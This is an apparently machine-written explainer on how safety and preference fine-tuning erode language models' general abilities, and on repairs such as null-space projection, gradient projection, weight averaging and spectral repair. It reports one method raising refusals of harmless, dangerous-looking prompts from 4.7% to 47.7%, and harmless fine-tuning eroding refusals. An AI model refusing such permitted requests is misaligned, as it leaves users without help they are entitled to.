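Accumulated drift should matter more as training continues, and the same paper includes a test with fifty times as many harmless examples. In the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the loss of refusal came early, with the share of harmful answers rising from 6% to 75% after the short training and standing at 71% after the long one. General knowledge kept getting worse, as MMLU accuracy fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the short training and to 28.0% after the long one, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

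LoRA slowed the loss of both knowledge and refusal. After the long training, MMLU accuracy was still 65.3%, but the share of harmful answers had risen to 45%, from 2% after the short training. Limiting the update protected knowledge much better than refusal, which fits the view that refusal is more sensitive to the same amount of change.

The long training run used more examples, which also provide more consistent pushes, so it doesn't isolate the noise-driven drift described earlier. Repeating the run with the same number of updates on the small dataset would show whether the amount of training or the extra data caused the loss of knowledge. To test the drift explanation's prediction about location, one could then restore blocks of layers that had moved equally far. If drift were the main cause, restoring each block should recover a similar share of the lost MMLU accuracy.

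## What can engineers do once they know where the damage is?

Engineers can protect an old ability before or during fine-tuning by limiting which weights change or in which directions they move. They can also try to recover it afterwards by editing the finished model. Choosing particular layers or heads requires knowing which ones matter, but most of the methods researchers have tested treat the whole network alike and rely on examples of the abilities to protect or on a copy of the base model.

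### Training only some of the weights

A map of the damage is most directly useful before training, when engineers are deciding which components to update. In Cai and colleagues' SFT experiments, for example, training only low-conflict attention heads preserved 2 to 4 points more general ability than training random heads. But freezing most of the weights doesn't fully protect old abilities. Yuan's partly frozen model still got worse at label-sorting.

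Engineers need to choose well which weights to train, because training fewer of them doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 67.3% to 43.3% when they trained all the weights, and to 16.8% when they trained only small LoRA corrections. The LoRA model also did better on a test of harmful prompts (80.8% vs. 59.4%), so its IFEval score may have fallen further simply because the safety training had a stronger effect on it.

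### Updates that leave stored outputs unchanged

Another option is to let every layer change, but only in directions that the old abilities don't use. This needs no map of components, but it does need examples of those abilities. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. The engineer runs the examples through the base model, records the vectors that reach this matrix, and collects them as the columns of a matrix $K$. After an update $\Delta$, the outputs for the same inputs are

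$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K.$$

If $\Delta K=0$, they are exactly what they were before. Updates with this property lie in the null space of $K$.

Take a matrix with a single row, $W=(3,\,1)$, and one stored input, $k=(1,\,2)^\top$, so that the output is 5. Training proposes the update $(1,\,1)$, which would raise the output by 3. The part of the update that points along $k$ is

$$\frac{1\times1+1\times2}{1^2+2^2}\,(1,\,2)=(0.6,\;1.2),$$

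and subtracting it leaves $(0.4,\,-0.2)$. The output now changes by $0.4\times1-0.2\times2=0$, and an update ten times as large would leave it unchanged too. The same goes for any multiple of $k$, such as $(2,\,4)^\top$. But for the input $(2,\,1)^\top$ the output changes by 0.6, because nothing protects that direction.

If this rule holds for every weight matrix and the other parameters stay fixed, the first layer's outputs on the stored examples don't change. The second layer then receives the same inputs as before, and so on up to the final answer.

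This protection limits what the model can learn. In the two-dimensional example, a second stored input in another direction would rule out every update. Language models have thousands of dimensions, but the stored examples contain many more tokens than that, so they may leave no direction completely unused.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore settle for directions that the examples hardly use. They took 1,000 examples of common-sense, maths and coding tasks and calculated the eigenvalues of $KK^\top$, which measure how strongly the stored inputs use each direction. Updates could only use directions with eigenvalues up to $c=0.0005$. This limits how much the stored outputs can change:

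$$\lVert\Delta K\rVert\le\sqrt{c}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\approx0.022\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The limit grows with the update, so this approximate version doesn't protect against arbitrarily large ones.

Two instruction-tuned models were trained with GRPO, without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The reward came from a safety classifier, so this was reinforcement learning but not preference fine-tuning.

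| Test | Llama-3-8B: before → after | Qwen2.5-7B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| MMLU | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

General ability hardly changed, except that Llama's win rate fell on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Ordinary GRPO did worse in the team's comparisons. Without the drift penalty, it made the models safe but greatly reduced their general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but removed much of the safety gain. DPO on safety labels from the same dataset lowered Llama's GSM8K score to 62.6%, though it lowered Qwen's by only a point.

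Niu and colleagues offer a proof that their method preserves core abilities, but it covers only outputs on the stored inputs and assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which can undo the projection. In the example above, Adam's first step would turn $(0.4,\,-0.2)$ into roughly $(1,\,-1)$ times the learning rate, and the stored output would change by $1-2=-1$ times the learning rate. To keep the guarantee, engineers have to apply the projection after Adam's rescaling.

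### Removing conflict from the gradient

Gradient projection protects the loss on a set of reference examples rather than each layer's outputs. An update perpendicular to the gradient of that loss leaves the loss unchanged to first order (ignoring curvature).

Sun, Zhang and colleagues calculated one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples about truthfulness. They turned these into two perpendicular unit vectors, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and subtracted the parts of the safety gradient that lie along them:

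$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}}=g_{\text{safe}}-\sum_{j}(g_{\text{safe}}\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

The vectors cover all the model's weights, so this method doesn't need a map of the damage either. Subtracting a small part of the safety gradient can be enough. If the safety gradient and a reference gradient have a cosine of −0.1, the component along the reference gradient makes up only 1% of the safety gradient's squared length but causes all of the first-order damage to that reference loss.

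The table shows results for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so this is one of the few direct tests of preference fine-tuning. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests. For comparison, the team averaged the DPO model's weights with the original model's, and separately mixed 10,000 general examples into the training data.

| Model | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
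| Ordinary DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO, then averaging | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| DPO with general examples | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

The projection recovered 87% of the loss on IFEval and kept 71% of the gain on StrongReject. Averaging recovered about as much on IFEval but kept only 40% of the safety gain, although a different averaging ratio would have traded one off against the other differently. Mixing in general examples lost almost all of the safety gain. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where DPO had done little damage to IFEval and MMLU, the projection raised the StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6. Avoiding conflict with old abilities doesn't obviously explain this improvement.

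The paper's headline figure is less convincing than these individual scores. For SFT followed by DPO on Llama, it reports an "average gain" of 33.0% with projection and 19.7% without. These figures match the mean of the percentage changes on ten tests, which gives much more weight to tests with low starting scores. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the original model scored 1.90%, the projected one 3.28% and the ordinarily trained one 0.28%. If SimpleQA were excluded, the average gain would be 29% with projection and 31% with ordinary training.

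Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a gentler projection that changes the safety gradient $g_s$ only if it conflicts with the gradient $g_r$ for reasoning tasks:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

With $g_r=(1,\,0)$, a safety gradient of $(-0.5,\,1)$ becomes $(0,\,1)$, while $(0.5,\,1)$ stays unchanged because it also helps reasoning. The method for DPO described above would remove the helpful part too. SAVeR² trains on safety and reasoning tasks together, using GRPO with rewards from programs and model-based graders, so it isn't strictly preference fine-tuning.

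In a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench fell the most, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Most of that drop happened during a short SFT warm-up before the projection, when the score fell to 34.9%. The team also trained the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

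These losses are small, but the paper's claim that projection effectively eliminates them is too strong. The benefit of projection also seems modest. When the researchers switched off the reasoning-preserving mechanism in the 7B model, accuracy on a maths test fell from 93.1% to 90.6%, and the LiveCodeBench score fell by 1.2 points, or about two problems.

### Why small steps matter

A first-order guarantee holds only near the weights where the gradient was calculated. Suppose the old loss is $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ and the model starts at $x=1$, $y=0$, where the loss is 0.5. The gradient points along $x$, so moving along $y$ does not change the loss to first order. But a move of length 1 along $y$ ends at $(1,\,1)$, where the loss is 1.0, because the slope in that direction starts at zero and rises during the move.

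Ten moves of length 0.1, each perpendicular to a newly calculated gradient, raise the loss by only 0.005 each, to 0.55. Ten such moves in the original direction would end at $(1,\,1)$ again. Small steps therefore help only if the engineer also recalculates the gradient. The bound that Sun, Liu and colleagues prove for SAVeR² has the same form:

$$\text{loss of reasoning ability}\;\le\;\frac{L}{2}\sum_t\eta_t^2\,\lVert d_t\rVert^2$$

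where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $d_t$ is the combined gradient, and $L$ limits how fast the reasoning gradient can change. With $L=1$ and ten steps of length 0.1, the bound is 0.05, exactly the damage in the example. It keeps growing as training continues, and it assumes exact gradients, while real training estimates them from small batches.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested how often their projection for DPO needs new reference gradients. Ordinary DPO lowered Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.3% to 1.6%. With projection, the score was 3.4% when they recalculated the gradients every five steps, 2.9% when they recalculated them every ten, and 1.5% when they never did. But the MMLU score was highest, at 74.9%, when they never recalculated the gradients.

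### Averaging the old and new weights

After training, the simplest repair is to average the new weights with the original ones. Lin and colleagues popularised this for RLHF in 2023, when they compared it with several other remedies, including LoRA and penalties for changing the weights. At almost any level of reward, the averaged model kept the most ability. They also tried replaying pretraining data, using up to four times as much of it as RLHF data, and averaging still did better on two of three groups of tests.

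Their improved version gives each group of layers its own ratio. They divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into three groups and calculated the new weights of group $k$ as

$$\theta_k=\alpha_k\,\theta_k^{\text{after}}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k^{\text{before}}.$$

Restoring one block of layers to its old weights, as in the experiments on variety, is the special case with $\alpha_k=0$ for that block and 1 elsewhere. Lin and colleagues held the average of the three ratios fixed and searched for the combination with the highest reward. Their method treats the layer groups differently without requiring engineers to know where the damage is.

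The groups behaved differently. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the old abilities, and did the same in models trained with DPO and PPO. The team suggests that the two kinds of task share basic features, such as representations of words, in early layers. Dividing the layers into six or nine groups worked slightly worse than using three, probably because the search overfitted the reward.

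On Zephyr-7B, a model tuned with DPO, the method raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The win rate on an instruction-following test rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, a gain not much larger than its standard error of about one point. Lin and colleagues recommend an average ratio of 0.2. If the formula is right as printed, this keeps only a fifth of the change from preference fine-tuning, so it's surprising that the win rate didn't fall.

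### Repairing a finished model

Averaging shrinks the useful and harmful parts of an update equally. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, try to separate them using only the two checkpoints, with no examples and no map. They subtract the base weights from the tuned ones and write each matrix of differences as a sum of simple patterns:

$$W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i s_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

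The singular value $s_i$ is the size of pattern $i$. In a matrix of pure random noise, all singular values lie below a predictable limit. The method estimates the noise from the median singular value. For a square matrix, it deletes every pattern smaller than about 2.86 times the median. It then adds the remaining patterns back to the base weights.

Abro and Tahir tested this on 14 models, made by training two small models with SFT on each of seven tasks separately. They ran nine other benchmarks on every model. Where fine-tuning had lowered a score by at least three points, the repair recovered 80.9% of the loss on average, compared with 76.3% for weight averaging. Where fine-tuning had raised a score by at least three points, the repair kept 73.1% of the gain, compared with 55.8% for weight averaging. Both methods kept about 97% of the performance on the task being trained.

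So the method's main advantage is that it preserves more of the gains. Abro and Tahir argue that forgetting comes largely from random noise that builds up during training, much as Luo and colleagues explain slow erasure. But averaging repaired almost as much damage without separating noise from signal, so the repair itself is weak evidence for Abro and Tahir's theory.

The method can't repair a model tuned with LoRA. A rank-16 update to a matrix with 3,000 rows and columns has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the median singular value is zero. The threshold is then zero too, and the method deletes nothing. The method may also work less well after DPO, though nobody has tested this. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that it discards useful changes if they are spread over many small patterns, and Yang and colleagues' account of DPO as many tiny shifts suggests that DPO's useful changes could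 be lost this way.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the tuned weights alone and add a small side network that corrects the model's final hidden state:

$$h_{\text{repaired}}=h_{\text{tuned}}+\lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}$$

A gate, $\lambda(x)$, depends on the prompt and should be close to 1 for general questions and close to 0 for questions from the domain the model was tuned for. To avoid training a new side network for every model, the team trained a generator on side networks for nine tuned models. The generator takes a "fingerprint", the average change in each layer's activations on 150 general prompts, and produces the side network for a new model with the same base. Of these repairs, this one comes closest to using a map of the damage, although the fingerprint shows where activations changed and not which changes caused the loss.

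The tuned models were LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on narrow tasks such as classifying legal clauses, not on preferences. Before repair, six models from domains that the generator hadn't seen averaged about 82% of the base models' score on 15 general benchmarks. Repair raised this to 93.4%, recovering about 62% of what they had lost, and the models kept 99.5% of their performance in their own domains.

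The repaired models also still have large losses on tasks where they have to write out an answer, which the average doesn't show. On one maths and two coding tests, the base Llama model averaged 34.7%, the tuned models 5.8% and the repaired ones 17.2%. Some of the repaired models' multiple-choice scores ended up above the base model's. The side networks used for training had learned from labelled general examples, so part of the improvement may be new learning.

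### Does a map of the damage help?

The component that patching identifies as damaged may not be the best place to make a repair. In a 2023 study, Hase and others used a form of activation patching to find the layers that mattered most when a model recalled a fact, then edited the weights of different layers to make it give another answer. The patching results did not predict which layers were best to edit.

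One possible explanation is that the information passes through many layers, so editing any of several other points may redirect the answer just as well. The study was about overwriting facts, so it doesn't directly show where to repair a forgotten ability.

But in other experiments, chosen components beat alternatives at the same budget. These components included the low-conflict heads, the five layers that Wang and colleagues gave extra capacity, and the block of layers that Zhang and colleagues restored in Llama and Gemma.

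These results are compatible with those of Hase and others, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues needed to know where the damage occurred. Zhang and colleagues found their block by testing which restorations worked, and Lin and colleagues similarly chose averaging ratios by reward.

HyperRepair gives a rough estimate of how much a map of the damage can help. The full method raised the average general score of tuned versions of Qwen by about 7 points. When Tang and colleagues left out the fingerprints and used the same side network for every version, the gain was 2.2 points smaller. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement didn't require knowing how each model's activations had changed.

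A direct test would start with a model that had lost an ability during DPO. Researchers could choose one set of layers by patching, another by trial restorations and a third at random. They could then undo equally large weight changes in each set and compare the resulting models on new questions. They would also have to measure how much of the preference training survived, because undoing all of that training would restore the ability too.

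### Checking a model before release

Developers could also audit a new checkpoint before release by comparing its components with those of the previous checkpoint and investigating any that had changed unusually. There is little evidence so far that this would reliably find lost abilities.

The size of the change in a model's weights is a poor sign of forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, changes in the outputs predicted forgetting much better than changes in the weights did. Niu and colleagues found that their projection moved the weights further than ordinary GRPO did while preserving general ability, though they used a kind of plot that can distort distances to judge how far the weights moved.

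Ordinary benchmarks already catch many problems if developers look at each score separately. In 13 of Abro and Tahir's 14 models, at least one score fell sharply. In the worst case, the GSM8K score of a Qwen3.5-4B model tuned on medical questions dropped from 93.0% to 1.1%. A component check would have to provide information that the benchmarks don't, such as a warning about abilities they don't cover. It could also help developers tell whether an ability was suppressed or erased. If restoring a few layers from before fine-tuning brings the score back, the rest of the model can still support the ability.

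To show that an audit works, researchers would need many fine-tuning runs, including harmless ones. They would use some runs to set the alarm's threshold and test it on others with different data and algorithms. The audit should predict which abilities have declined, and do so better than a simple comparison of the original and fine-tuned models' outputs.

False alarms matter as well. Suppose 10 of 100 checkpoints have lost an important ability. An alarm that catches 9 of them but also flags 20% of the 90 healthy ones would go off 27 times, and 18 of those would be false alarms. That many false alarms might be acceptable if each one only triggers more testing, but not if it blocks a release.

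Outside auditors would also need the weights of both checkpoints to make the comparison. For a closed model, only the developer can provide them.

### What protection costs

The methods need different data and add different amounts of work.

| Method | Needs a map of components? | What it needs | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection (Niu and colleagues) | No | 1,000 general examples | 5% more time per step than GRPO without the penalty, in Llama |
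| Gradient projection (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) | No | 200 examples per protected ability | 61% more training time than plain SFT |
| SAVeR² (Sun, Liu and colleagues) | No | Reasoning tasks with checkable answers | A reasoning gradient at every step |
| Averaging by layer group (Lin and colleagues) | No, only a division into groups | Both checkpoints and a reward model | A search for the ratios |
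| Spectral repair (Abro and Tahir) | No | Both checkpoints | Minutes on one GPU |
| HyperRepair (Tang and colleagues) | Uses activation changes in each layer | 150 general prompts and repairs for related models | A side network that runs for every token |

Methods that rely on reference data protect only what the data cover. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only the helpfulness gradient, Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.9%, compared with 3.2% when they used only the truthfulness gradient. SAVeR² had a more serious gap, because its reasoning data protected maths and coding but not the model's willingness to answer harmless questions. On prompts that only look dangerous, the 7B model's refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts with their own rewards reduced it to 22.3%.

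Protection can also preserve behaviour that developers want to remove. When Niu and colleagues increased their reference data from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved but the models became less safe. They attribute this to the smaller space left for safety training. Harmful requests probably depend on some of the same directions as ordinary tasks, since writing malware takes the same coding skills as writing a calendar app.

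Repairs that move a model back towards its base version carry the same risk, because along with lost skills they can bring back bad habits that training had corrected. Abro and Tahir's medical version of Qwen refused 99.5% of harmful prompts, up from 95.0% in the base model. After the repair that restored most of its maths ability, it refused 91.5%.
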